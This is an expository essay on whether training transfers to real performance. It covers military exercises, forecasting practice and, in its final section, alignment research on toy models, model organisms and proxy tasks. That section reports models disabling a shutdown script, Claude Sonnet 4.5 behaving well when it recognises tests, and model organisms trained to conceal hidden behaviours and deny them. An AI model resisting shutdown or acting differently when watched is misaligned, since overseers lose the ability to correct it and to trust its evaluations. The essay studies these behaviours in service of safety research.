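The Army's National Training Center in California applies the same idea to ground combat. Brigades visit for a few weeks to fight a resident opposing force, which in the 1990s used variations of Soviet tactics, according to the *Report on Staff Trip to Army Training Facilities*. Lasers and sensors replace live fire in the mock battles, and instruments record where each vehicle goes. *Analysis of Organizational Performance at the US Army National Training Center*, by Werner, Leone and colleagues, describes 14-day rotations that also include a live-fire exercise.

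After each battle, the unit holds an after-action review. A trainer leads the discussion, but the participants have to work out what happened, why, and what to do differently. The recordings help settle disagreements, and junior soldiers can criticise their superiors' decisions. In 1975, after research indicated that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions, the Air Force started a comparable exercise, Red Flag, to give pilots those ten missions in training.

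In *Relationships Among CCF Performance, Optempo, and Mission Performance*, Keesling and Ford (2002) examined whether units that train more at home do better at the centre. They studied seven brigades that visited in 1989 and 1990. Each could win up to 12 missions against the opposing force, and none won more than five.

| Brigade's training and staffing | Correlation with missions won |
|---|---|
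| Miles driven per combat vehicle in the previous six months | 0.60 |
| Realism of the opponents in home training | 0.73 |
| Share of officers in place for at least four months | 0.63 |
| Complaints that a lack of equipment hurt training | −0.93 |
| Level reached on a tank gunnery simulator | −0.61 |

With seven brigades, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.75 in either direction to reach the usual standard of significance, and only the equipment correlation in this table does. Officers rated their home opponents after their visit, so those who had just lost badly may have been more inclined to call their home opponents unrealistic.

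The negative result for the gunnery simulator doesn't mean practicing on it made anyone worse. An earlier analysis of platoons had found simulator practice helped. Crews needed a long time together to reach the simulator's higher levels, and the brigades with the most stable crews happened to do less field training. Keesling and Ford suggest that those brigades' commanders may have relied too much on crew stability.

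Keesling and Ford also fitted an equation that predicts missions won from miles driven and officer stability. It accounts for 91 percent of the variation between brigades, and 100 extra miles per vehicle goes with about 0.6 more wins. But they had more than 20 other measures to choose from when they added officer stability, and with only seven brigades, a close fit is easy to find by luck. Still, an earlier study also linked mileage to success, and *The Relationship of Unit Training and Personnel Factors to Combat Performance* found that units did better when their leaders had been in post longer.

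All these studies measure success in another exercise, much like the flight experiments that tested pilots in a second simulator. They can't show that the same brigades would have done better in a war.

### The battle of 73 Easting

The 1991 Gulf War offered a chance to study how American units' training related to their performance in combat. For *Unit Training in the Gulf War*, Horowitz, Orlansky and colleagues (1995) searched for records linking the two and found almost nothing they could use. The Army's centre for collecting lessons had no instructions to gather data on either. Units had scored their own gunnery and exercises but apparently hadn't kept the records.

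One battle, 73 Easting, named after a line on the map, is documented in unusual detail. On 26 February 1991, Eagle Troop, a US cavalry unit with nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles, came over a low rise in a sandstorm and met a dug-in force of Iraq's Republican Guard. It attacked at once, and within about 40 minutes it had destroyed dozens of tanks and other vehicles without losing any of its own.

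Researchers later used SIMNET, a network of tank and aircraft simulators, to reconstruct the fighting. They recorded the positions of wrecked tanks, followed vehicle tracks and missile wires across the sand, interviewed the soldiers, and had about ten members of the regiment correct the first version.

Many people have taken the battle as proof that hard, realistic training works. Eagle Troop's commander, Captain H. R. McMaster, had drilled his soldiers for a year, with plenty of fuel and ammunition and little turnover. They then spent five weeks in the desert practising the exact plan they would use. McMaster recalled that once the shooting started he could not direct each crew, and that the crews knew what to do without him.

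Horowitz and colleagues agree that the troop trained and fought very well, but they couldn't tell which parts of the training had contributed. The neighbouring troops didn't have McMaster's programme, yet they also won overwhelmingly, and Iraqi fire killed only one American in the whole engagement. Factors the troops shared, such as the regiment's training and equipment, therefore explain the victory better than one captain's methods. Only the American crews had thermal sights, which let them see through the blowing sand.

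Technology isn't a full explanation either. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) notes that US Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights lost fewer tanks than the Army did, even though their opponents included heavy divisions that fought back. He argues that the new weapons were so effective because the Iraqis made mistakes that a skilled army would have avoided. If he is right, the battle is evidence that a skill gap matters a great deal, and a similar American force could expect much heavier losses against a better opponent.

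### Exercises that favour one side

An exercise can also mislead the people who run it. U.S. Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million exercise that combined computer simulation with live manoeuvres by some of its 13,500 participants. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", a concept for winning quickly with superior information and technology.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side, Red. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) recounts that the American side, Blue, issued an ultimatum and Van Riper responded by attacking first. Missiles and explosive-laden speedboats overwhelmed Blue's fleet defences and sank 19 simulated ships, including an aircraft carrier, in perhaps ten minutes.

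The controllers put the ships back in play. Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), records that they counted only four as destroyed, none of them a major warship, so that Blue could continue. The simulation had been unfair to Blue in one respect, because its ships couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. But a naval expert found that removing every hit by those missiles saved only one ship.

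The controllers later ordered Red to expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them. When Blue couldn't assemble enough troops to take four defended islands, the controllers had Red surrender two. They had also assumed that once Blue destroyed Red's main communications, Red would switch to phones, which Blue could intercept. Van Riper was using couriers and signal lights instead. Until he persuaded the controllers to drop the assumption, Blue got credit for a tactic that Red had prepared for.

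Van Riper distrusted the concept before he began, so his account needs support from another source. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* concedes, in a passage Zenko quotes, that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Yet the report's summary calls the exercise the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

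The organisers had a reasonable motive for refloating the fleet. Paratroopers and marines were available for a live landing in only one 36-hour window, and they couldn't have practised it if the exercise had ended. Blue's commander said he learned a great deal from the defeat, and his side fended off later attacks. Restarting after a loss is normal in training, but senior officials were wrong to treat the scripted victory as evidence when they told reporters that the exercise had validated every major concept.

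Weapons tests before Vietnam had a similar bias. Testers fired missiles at high-flying drones that didn't manoeuvre, and blamed any failure on poor maintenance or a badly run test. They predicted that the Sparrow would hit 71 percent of the time, but Angevine reports that less than 9 percent of the Sparrows fired in the first four years of fighting brought down an aircraft.

### What an army can check before a war

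An exercise is most useful as a test when the opponent is free to win. Organisers can restart an exercise freely for practice, but they should set aside at least one run whose result stands. Someone other than the supporters of the concept being tested should choose the opposing commander and judge disputed events. The opponents should also change from time to time, because units can learn a resident force's habits and use them to beat it.

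Armies can run controlled experiments on exercises, though not on wars. They could randomly choose which brigades get extra simulator time before visiting the National Training Center, then compare how many missions each group wins. That would remove the doubt about stable crews and field training in Keesling and Ford's results, but it would need far more than seven brigades.

Planners should write down their predictions before an exercise or a war, including what would count as failure. An army preparing for attacks by small drones, for instance, could record how many it expects a unit to stop, then let a separate team attack however it likes. Written predictions also help planners learn from a victory, because they can show that the planners misjudged how the war would go. The coalition won the Gulf War easily, but according to Biddle, the best published forecast of its casualties was three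 times too high, and most were more than ten times too high.

Each real encounter is then a chance to correct the training, if someone keeps records. Horowitz and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to record, using the same format for exercises and combat, and automating as much of the collection as possible. The corrections also have to come quickly. The MiGs changed their tactics in August 1967, but the Air Force didn't form its first squadron to imitate them in training until October 1972, three months before the fighting ended.

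## Using quickly resolved forecasting questions to train long-range judgment

An army may wait decades to learn whether it predicted the next war correctly, but a forecaster can choose questions that resolve within weeks. The forecaster gives a probability that something will happen by a set date, waits, scores the forecast, and repeats this with many questions. Some people do this hoping to get better at judging the next ten or fifty years, which makes the short questions a surrogate task. Brief training improves answers to short questions, but almost no one has tested whether it improves answers to long ones.

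### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 80 percent likely happen about 80 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Good forecasters must also distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. In a city where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who said "30 percent" every morning would be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts wouldn't separate wet days from dry ones.

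The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. For a yes-or-no question it is

(*f* − *x*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

Suppose eight out of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave every event 80 percent is perfectly calibrated and scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16. A forecaster who gave 90 percent to the eight that happened and 10 percent to the two that didn't is slightly underconfident but scores 0.01, which is far better.

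Under this rule, exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70 percent, and a worse score of 0.30 by reporting 100 percent.

### What training does on short questions

The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Forecasters answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed.

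The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to work alone or in teams, with or without a training module of about 45 minutes. The more effective of two modules taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. The table gives Brier scores from the second year. Mellers and colleagues add the squared errors for both answers, which doubles the score, so always answering 50 percent would give 0.50.

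| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Over the tournament's four years, training improved scores by 6 to 12 percent, a good result for less than an hour of training. The superforecasters did much better, but they were the top 2 percent of the first year's forecasters, and the researchers had put them in elite teams. Their scores show that forecasting skill lasts from one year to the next, but they don't show that training can produce it.

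Practice without training seems to have helped less. People who had already spent a year in the tournament did not score significantly better than newcomers. People who made more forecasts per question did score better, though part of their advantage may have come from using fresher news.

Every group in the table improved as the deadline approached, so following the news matters. A score on these questions measures how closely a forecaster's probabilities matched events over a few months. A forecaster can score well by understanding a country's politics or by searching the news quickly and thoroughly, but quick searching helps little with a question about 2050.

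### Does calibration carry over to new material?

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, had people give probabilities for 200 answers to general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after each. People improved a lot, and almost all of the improvement came from the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A three-session version produced the same pattern.

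People may be learning a simple correction. In a typical example from *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, someone discovers that they are right only 65 percent of the time when they feel 80 percent sure, and starts saying 65 instead. Thorndike and Woodworth's subject "Be." learned a similar correction when guessing areas, and it worked on new shapes because the error was the same there. If the error on a new task is in the opposite direction, the correction increases it.

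In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. When the analysts estimated a range for a city's population, they were overconfident before the course and less so afterwards. When they judged whether one city was larger than another, they were underconfident before the course and even more so afterwards. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The study had no control group, but the most likely explanation is that the course lowered the analysts' confidence in general without giving them a better sense of what they knew.

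*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, by Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, reports a more encouraging result. Among 153 business students who forecast American football over 11 weeks, less than half an hour of the more challenging training modestly improved calibration and accuracy. Football results arrive every week, however, so the study shows transfer only to questions that resolve quickly.

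The writer Raemon, who runs workshops on planning, reports that he got good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but that the skill carried over poorly when he started making predictions about topics he cared about. This is one person's experience, without published scores, though it fits the limited transfer in the experiments.

### Forecasts that waited decades

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also predicted secessions and border changes. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores. The table uses the ordinary Brier scale from 0 to 1. "Base rate" is the score for assigning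 every country a probability equal to the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and years ahead | Experts | Other forecasters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
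| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

People can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that did declare themselves nuclear powers in that time and 9 percent to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. Experts on borders had no such advantage over other forecasters.

The evidence is thin, as Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving topics to give participants a chance of predicting well. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status.

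The nuclear experts were ahead at both five and 25 years, while the border experts were never ahead. This pattern would be expected if skill at shorter range carries over within a topic. But the forecasts overlap, because Pakistan's 1998 tests counted towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts made in 1997. Five years is also far longer than a typical tournament question lasts, and nobody in the study received training.

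Older records are even less helpful. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed them in a 2019 report for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, and concluded that we can learn little from them about forecasts of ten years or more. Many are too vague to score. One, from 1964, was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with, so a good record might only mean that they had picked easy questions. Muehlhauser also points out that most Good Judgment Project questions lasted one to six months, so they can't supply the missing evidence about long-range forecasts.

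### Near-term accuracy and estimates of existential risk

To connect short-range and long-range forecasting directly, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022 about events in the next few years and about catastrophes as late as 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172 questions to resolve. The correlations between people's accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero.

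Comparing participants' accuracy so far can't yet settle the disagreement between high and low estimates of risk. Short-range skill may still help with long-range judgment, since nobody knows which estimates are right. The participants also differed little in accuracy, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups.

Superforecasters and experts had similar overall scores but differed widely on AI. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the outcomes that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had assigned a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. Accuracy on AI questions therefore matters when choosing whom to trust on AI, although four outcomes are too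 few to rank individuals.

### What short questions leave out

Forecasters can do well on short-range questions by assuming that little will change. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The no-change rule gets worse over longer periods. In Tetlock's data, always predicting that borders would stay put scored 0.10 at five years and 0.23 at 25, where lower is better. A forecaster who has learned from hundreds of short-range questions to bet on the status quo may keep doing so on long-range ones, where that bet is much less accurate. Expecting breakthroughs everywhere would not fix the problem, because the people who underestimated AI were also too optimistic about green hydrogen. It cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

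Long questions also require people to add up risk over time. If an event has the probability *f* in each period and the periods are independent, its probability over *T* periods is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

If the risk of an event is constant, a 20 percent chance that it happens within five years becomes 36 percent within ten and 67 percent within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people whose first estimate was at least 10 percent raised it by less than a constant risk would imply for the longer periods. The risk may not be constant, but people can practise this part of long-range judgment today because they can check the arithmetic at once.

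Getting enough feedback on long-range forecasts is a harder problem. It takes about 60 independent forecasts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that events someone rates 80 percent likely happen only 65 percent of the time. A keen forecaster can collect that many in a year of short-range questions. Asking 60 long-range questions at once doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may depend on one another. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) points out that forecasters who get no feedback along the way should expect to be well calibrated only if they see the events as independent. For example, if someone gives a 30 percent chance to each of 20 events that all depend on fast progress in AI, all 20 might happen or none might, and the forecaster would learn little more from either result than from a single question.

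Tournament forecasters also answer questions that other people wrote, which gives them no practice at deciding what to ask. Someone planning for the next 20 years has to decide which questions to ask before trying to answer them.

### Linking short questions to long ones

One proposal is to find near-term indicators, events that will resolve soon and are more likely under one view of the future than another. Suppose a forecaster gives a long-run claim 20 percent, and thinks an indicator has a 60 percent chance of happening within two years if the claim is true and 40 percent if it is false. If the indicator happens, the claim should rise to 27 percent. If it doesn't, the claim should fall to 14. (Alignment researchers can treat the results of their next experiments as indicators in the same way.)

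The 60 and the 40 are the weak point, because the outcome shows whether the indicator happened but not whether the forecaster was right about its connection to the distant future. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe good stand-ins for long-run outcomes as elusive and allow that the gains from better forecasting may be limited to the next one to five years.

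Conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, can expose the reasoning behind a forecast. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 who both gave North Korea an 18 percent chance of having nuclear weapons by 2007. One thought the regime had a 20 percent chance of surviving and, if it did, a 90 percent chance of getting the bomb. The other thought it had a 90 percent chance of surviving and, if it did, a 20 percent chance of getting the bomb. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006, so each person had made one good estimate and one bad one, but their 18 percent forecasts alone would not have shown this.

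Such questions can mislead people about causes. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting Covid deaths with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose a mandate when deaths are high, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with one. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged. However, nobody can score the answer for the policy that the government doesn't choose.

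Their method for questions like this scores forecasters on how well they predict the answers of other skilled forecasters. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and tested the method on ten short questions about topics such as oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win prizes by lottery. The two competing groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group. The group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better on a measure that covered each person's whole range of estimates.

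Scoring people on how well they predict one another's answers therefore seems to make them try harder when no correct answer is available, but it also rewards them for sharing a mistake. If the Forecasting Research Institute had scored superforecasters this way on the Mathematical Olympiad question, answers near 2.3 percent would have scored best. This is a serious fault in a training method, because people could get better at predicting the consensus without learning anything about the future.

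A better practice programme would include questions with several time ranges, from a month to five years, and score each range separately. Forecasters would write some of the questions themselves and record their reasons, so that they could later see which assumption had failed. The organisers could also measure transfer directly by randomly assigning half the participants to a year of practice on short-range questions, then scoring everyone on the same two- and five-year questions. They would still have to assume that skill at five years is related to skill at 25, but that is a smaller extrapolation than one from 102 days.

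## Training alignment judgment on toy models and current AI systems

Alignment researchers have much the same problem as long-range forecasters, because the AI systems they most need to judge don't exist yet. They hope to develop alignment judgment, a sense of what will matter for those later systems, by working on current ones. This raises the questions of whether findings about today's systems hold for later ones, and whether working on today's systems makes researchers better judges of later ones.

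A researcher's findings and judgment may not both transfer to later models. Someone might spend a year on a finding that doesn't hold for the next models and still learn to look for simple explanations first. Another researcher might know dozens of findings that do hold up without getting any better at recognizing new ones that will.

Most of the evidence is about whether findings transfer from one model to another. For example, Anthropic reports that AI agents found a method for making a model less deceptive, and that it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The method also did better than ideas from experienced researchers. This result isn't evidence that working on small models teaches anyone to recognise such methods in advance.

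### Toy models, model organisms and deployed models

Toy models are small enough for a researcher to understand completely. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used them to study superposition, in which a neural network represents more features (such as whether a text is in French) than it has separate places to store them. One tiny network was trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. It gave each feature its own direction in a plane, with the five directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

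Suppose one feature is on with a strength of 1. The signal for each of the five features is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the active one, so the signals are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The network subtracts a little from each and sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the correct feature. But if two features that aren't neighbours are on together, their signals fall to 0.19 each, and the feature between them gets a signal of 0.62 although it is off. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

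A researcher can predict a toy model's behavior by hand, change the network and see the result in minutes. This is good practice at explaining a mechanism, but it gives no practice at deciding whether the mechanism matters in a large model, because whoever built the toy model has already made that decision.

A model organism is an AI model that researchers train to show a particular fault so that they can study it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from one language model. They gave each one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and trained it further not to admit the behaviour. An auditor questions the model and tries to identify the behaviour. Since the researchers know which behaviour each model has, they can mark every attempt, which is rarely possible with a fault that arose by accident.

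Judgments about why deployed models behave as they do can't be checked against known answers. In one experiment, researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers at Google DeepMind then read the written reasoning of their own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Once the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted, so confusion may not explain every case.

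This investigation required deciding whether an alarming result meant what it seemed to mean, which the pentagon network doesn't require. By analogy with flight simulators, a deployed model has the most physical fidelity of the three because it most resembles the systems that will follow it. Its cognitive fidelity depends on which decisions the researcher makes while studying it. Someone who only runs a standard test on the latest model may get less practice at alignment judgment than someone who has to work out why a model organism misbehaves.

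### Do findings about current AI hold for later systems?

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (Ruthenis, 2023) argues that evidence from current AI systems mostly doesn't apply to AGI. The classic worry about AI concerns systems that model the world and plan towards goals as people do, only more powerfully. Ruthenis accepts the evidence that language models don't secretly plot, but takes it as a sign that they aren't the dangerous kind of system. On this view, reassuring findings about language models are true but irrelevant to the classic worry. The danger would come when developers changed the design to make it more capable, without noticing that they had removed whatever made it safe.

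The argument relies on the premise that one limit keeps language models both safe and unable to make outstanding scientific discoveries. AI systems have since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with that premise. Ruthenis could reply that the claim still holds for the models of 2023 because developers now train these systems very differently. But if one limit does explain both, today's systems have lost some of their safety by overcoming it, and researchers have good reason to study them.

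One critic, replying to Ruthenis, agreed that "AI" covers very different things but thought "nearly no data" was far too strong, because existing AI does well at so many tasks that it has probably captured some of the abilities that make human thought general. The critic also pointed out that no current system works under the most concerning conditions, in which it would have a complex goal, face situations nobody can simulate, and be capable of a catastrophic mistake. The theories that predict disaster under those conditions also predict roughly the good behaviour researchers see now. If so, that behaviour is weak evidence against the theories, and researchers should use current systems to test theories instead of simply extrapolating from how those systems behave.

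In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons why a good test result can mislead. An AI may have learned to hide its misbehaviour. It may behave well only while people have power over it. Today's systems may lack the abilities that will matter, much as mice are imperfect stand-ins for human patients. And systems far beyond human ability may be too strange for anyone to prepare for.

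When Karnofsky wrote this, few AI systems seemed able to deceive their supervisors, so his first problem was mostly theoretical. That has changed. In 2025 Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. Researchers then found a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it. The rate rose to about 8 percent. (The subtraction may have removed or added something else that affected behaviour, so 8 percent isn't necessarily how often the model would misbehave outside a test.)

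The case matters for training judgment because a familiar cue changed meaning. A researcher could reasonably treat a lower score as a sign of progress with earlier models, but needed to treat it as a reason for suspicion with Sonnet 4.5. This is a setting for negative transfer, like a pilot's move to a cockpit where the flap lever works the other way, and long experience with older models could make the mistake more likely. Theorists had expected AI systems to recognise tests for years before anyone saw much of it. That counts in favour of theory, but it would be stronger evidence if somebody had also scored the theorists' other predictions.

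### Proxy tasks and the lesson of sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, studies what happens inside AI models. In December 2025 it announced that it had given up its most ambitious aim, a nearly complete account of how a network works. The team now starts each project from a real goal, such as catching a model that is deceiving its developers, and then chooses a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the goal that can be tested on today's models. The team uses a task only if success at it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal.

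The team had learned this from sparse autoencoders, tools that grew out of the work on superposition. A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo superposition by splitting a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For much of 2024, the team measured progress by how closely the features could reconstruct the original activity. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew how good they had to be or what an improvement meant for safety.

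The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had expected classifiers built on these features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The features were also no better than the simpler subtraction method at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. They were useful, however, for finding things nobody was looking for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

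Superposition is one of the few ideas that researchers can follow from a toy model to large ones. It has stayed relevant, but guesses about how useful the resulting tools would be were too optimistic. The reconstruction score rose steadily without showing whether anything carried over, as a trainee's score in a flight simulator can.

The team's approach rests on the beliefs that very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon and that the first dangerous systems will look roughly like current language models. Someone who rejects the second belief has less reason to trust any proxy task on today's models. Even someone who accepts it can optimize too much for the proxy. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it is about to lie. This detector could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every model that lies competently.

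Other researchers object that measurable tasks steer people away from deep discoveries. Newton, for example, could not have said in advance what a theory of motion would be useful for. A commenter on Raemon's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* similarly argues that feedback works well in engineering, where people know their goal, but that early science often consists of working out what the goal should be. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but asks them to check after a couple of weeks whether an idea helps them predict or achieve anything.

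The team's argument is stronger when the goal is to train judgment, because a researcher who never makes a claim that could fail gets no feedback, however deep the work is. But practicing only on proxy tasks would not teach researchers to choose a good proxy, which is a large part of alignment judgment.

### Are model organisms better practice than real models?

Nanda's team doubts that open-ended exploration of toy models and model organisms is worthwhile, because researchers may end up studying quirks of an artificial system. In the discussion that followed, another researcher argued that artificial systems are often a better proxy for future systems than current models are. Future systems, in this researcher's view, will take a lot of resources to examine, be aware of their situation and perhaps work against their examiners, and most current models don't have these properties.

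That researcher's example was prefilling, in which an examiner writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. Prefilling works well now, perhaps because models don't check for it, so an experiment on an ordinary model would make it look dependable. An experiment on a model organism that had learned about prefilling might give the opposite result and be a better guide to later systems.

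The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. The DeepMind side accepted model organisms for testing one specific, expected property, and the other researcher accepted that real models are better for discovering things nobody expected. That division is sensible, but a model organism's value then depends on whether its designer has guessed the right property.

*AuditBench* shows how much results can differ between one artificial model and another. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it different tools. The agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue.

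Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it. The gain largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. Tools that look inside the model raised the AI auditor's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest targets, but often made the auditor worse on harder ones. A person who learned to audit on the easy models might therefore come to prefer the wrong tools. This is a guess, because nobody has run the comparison with people.

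### Model organisms with unintended faults

Training a model to have one fault can give it others. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports two to three weeks of exploratory tests on three families of model organisms: the *AuditBench* models, models trained to play characters such as a poet, and models with emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment happens when training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

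Arcadia Alignment measured how consistently each model chose between possible outcomes, on a scale where 1 is fully coherent. Almost every model organism scored well below the model it came from. Most still did well on a standard test of general knowledge, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the change. The organisms also followed instructions less well. One, built on a model that normally reasons in writing before it answers, used its reasoning section correctly 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent.

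The other main finding was leaked training text. Some of the *AuditBench* models had learned their behaviour from documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4, made by a fictional company called Nexus. Of 18,584 completions from one set of these models, 15.2 percent mentioned one of those names. One model, given only the words "Imagine a world", discussed PRISM-4's opaque answers. In a sample of 300 leaks, 41 percent had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden behaviour as an established fact. If the sample is typical, about 3 percent of all the completions revealed the hidden behaviour in response to an unrelated prompt.

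Commenters objected to several of the measures. One of the *AuditBench* developers said they had deliberately trained their models without written reasoning, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning sections. Their main experiments also used a different base model. Another commenter said that a model trained to be poetic or flattering should be expected to follow precise instructions less well. The same commenter added that the losses in general knowledge were small, and that how well a model predicts web text isn't a suitable measure for chat models. This commenter thought the model organisms were worse assistants with overly obvious quirks, which matters for auditing tests but much less for research on character or emergent misalignment.

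These objections weaken the claim that the models are broadly damaged, but they don't account for the leaks. The 15.2 percent figure comes from models that the developers hardly used, so the rate may be lower in the main set. But a separate team reported similar leaks in many public model organisms. The team built a tool that looks for text to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than an ordinary model does, and reported that an auditor using it identified the hidden behaviour in 73 percent of *AuditBench* cases, more than with any other tool tested.

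A future model that learned to deceive in some other way would have no such documents to leak. An auditor who got good at spotting them would be relying on a cue that exists only in the practice task, much like a batter who watches the hand of the bowling machine's operator.

Feedback from real models can be unreliable too. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same model answers using different AI judges and different thresholds for counting an answer as misaligned. The measured rate of emergent misalignment ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular opinions about art and design, and 5.88 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A researcher who predicts that a training set will cause misalignment, and sees a rate of 6 percent, may conclude that the prediction was right when any unusual training set would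 have produced a similar rate.

### Exercises for building judgment

Several exercises aim to improve a researcher's judgment, but none has a measured effect on how well people judge later AI systems.

Raemon, the writer whose calibration practice carried over poorly, builds his exercises around fast feedback. *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* describes his method, in which people solve hard puzzles with definite answers, work out how they could have solved them better, and look for exercises closer to their real work. In one exercise, they play a puzzle game in which they must write a complete plan before making a move and give a probability that each step will work.

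Raemon's *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”* describes three junior alignment researchers who tried this. Each decided that the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of about 70 percent. They made nine such predictions in total, and all were wrong. Even if each prediction had a 30 percent chance of being right, nine independent predictions would all fail only 4 percent of the time. A later group that included more experienced people seemed to do better, and one member's first plan was correct.

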